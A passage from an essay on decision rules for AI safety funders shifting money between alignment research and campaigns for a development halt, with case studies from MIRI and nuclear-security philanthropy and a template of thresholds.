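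Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* includes a condition for reversal, which both of these rules lack. In the global pause he imagined in 2023, developers could resume once it was clear how to advance somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, and would pause again before going beyond that point. He thought this cycle might last for decades. Applying the rule would require deciding what counts as negligible, but under it resuming needs as much justification as stopping.

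MIRI, the research institute where Scher and his colleagues work, has moved in the opposite direction to the worked example. In its 2024 strategy update, it made policy and communications a higher priority than alignment research because it had lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and because its communications had worked better than expected. It cited the surprising abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the public's reaction to interviews and articles about extinction. In the model's terms, its estimate of a had fallen and its estimate of the gain in p had risen.

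MIRI continued to fund some research, and it published a staff member's objection that research was MIRI's greater strength. These are good practices. But MIRI explained its evidence only after deciding, so outsiders can't tell whether other evidence would have led it to stay focused on research. It also set no condition for returning to that focus.

The best published criteria for moving resources come from the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* programme. The programme had two goals, a more stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The foundation hired an outside firm, ORS Impact, to assess whether progress put those goals within sight, whether the foundation's theory of how to reach them was sound, and whether there would still be opportunities to make progress in time. In 2020, the evaluators found no clear path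 to either goal, and the foundation wound the programme down.

Yet the evaluators also found that grantees had done a great deal to reduce nuclear risk, by helping to keep channels open between governments and by developing credible policies. The foundation asked whether the final goals were within reach, which is close to measuring p. A funder deciding where to put the next dollar also needs to know how much that dollar could still achieve.

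AI safety funders say less about how they would move between strategies. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving explains why it expects to commit more than $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2026, and says that a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, but it gives no condition for moving money between alignment and prevention. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a changing group of independent assessors, who can support work outside its donors' stated priorities. This helps keep one person's opinion from deciding everything, but it doesn't set a threshold for moving money.

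### How a good rule can still fail

#### Counting the same evidence twice

Wald's test assumes independent observations (*Sequential probability ratio test*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics), so counting the same event more than once could trigger a move by mistake. For example, if five headlines about the same failed vote were each counted with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, the product would be 3.7, which is above the upper boundary.

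A funder can avoid this by grouping observations that share a cause and giving each group a single ratio. If two observations are only partly related, the funder can ask how likely the second would be under each hypothesis, given the first.

#### Gaming the trigger

If a funder announces that it will withdraw its money unless a committee votes within six months, lobbyists for AI companies only have to delay the vote until the seventh month. A prevention group whose funding depends on the number of bill sponsors might also recruit sponsors for a bill that does almost nothing, just to keep its grant.

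Some observations are harder to manipulate, such as visits to randomly chosen offices, provided someone outside the group makes the selection and judges whether the bills matter. A funder can also publish its hypothesis and the general kinds of evidence it will use, but leave the exact numbers in a sealed document with another organisation. This makes it harder for grantees to plan, so the funder should at least promise them notice before their funding ends.

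#### Everyone moving at once

The worked example assumes that other funders won't change what they fund. That assumption is risky in AI safety because a few funders provide most of the money. According to rough figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving expects to provide about 56% of the field's funding in 2026. Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation together account for about 90%. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it is unlikely to support a halt.

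Smaller sources aren't fully independent either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant list shows that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main donors, both gave money through the same grant round. *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars, but most of it depends on a tiny number of advisers. If those advisers share a threshold, prevention groups could lose nearly all their funding in one season.

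Nuclear funders left years apart, but the field still became dependent on one foundation. The Hewlett Foundation began a temporary nuclear programme in 2008 without setting an end date and made its last grants in 2014, according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). MacArthur, by then the largest remaining foundation in the field, left a decade later.

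AI funders could privately share their thresholds for leaving prevention and agree that only one will leave in each review period. The others would then recalculate before moving, because the first departure would make an additional dollar for prevention more valuable.

#### Changing the threshold afterwards

A funder that likes its grantees will be tempted to explain away bad news. When six months pass without a vote, it may decide that nine months was always more realistic. It could just as easily find a reason to withdraw funding early after an unpleasant meeting.

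The funder should be able to change its rules, because some will turn out to be badly designed, but changes should apply only to evidence that hasn't arrived yet. If the funder overrides the current rule, it should publish the rule's original result, its reasons for the override, and the name of whoever approved it. Repeated exceptions in the same direction would show that the rule isn't determining how resources are allocated.

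### A one-page template

The entries in the right-hand column are examples for a foundation that supports both strategies.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A further unit of prevention effort raises the chance of a halt by about 0.4 percentage points, not 1.5 |
| Starting probability | 10%, with a paragraph of reasons |
| Observations | Sponsorship by visited and unvisited offices; committee votes after an incident; proposals for verified limits |
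| Likelihood ratios | One for each result, including the result that favours prevention; one per group of related observations |
| Break-even probability | 14%, with a range of 8% to 34% for different estimates of what campaigning achieves |
| Threshold for leaving | q reaches 29% |
| Threshold for returning | q falls to 5% |
| Size of the move | From 51% of the budget for prevention to 45%, over two grant rounds |
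| Minimum for prevention | A legislative team with a current draft bill, and trials of chip monitoring |
| Minimum for alignment | Three experienced research groups with access to frontier models |
| Review dates | 30 June and 31 December each year; final decision on 31 December 2028 |
| Event that restarts the calculation | An AI accident that kills people, or a signed US-China agreement to limit training |
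| Judge | Two outsiders who receive no money from the foundation and hold no shares in AI companies |
| Other funders | Ask the three largest about their plans before moving; don't leave in the same review period as another large funder |
| Notice to grantees | Twelve months |
| Changes to this page | Apply only to future evidence; publish the old version and the reasons for any exception |
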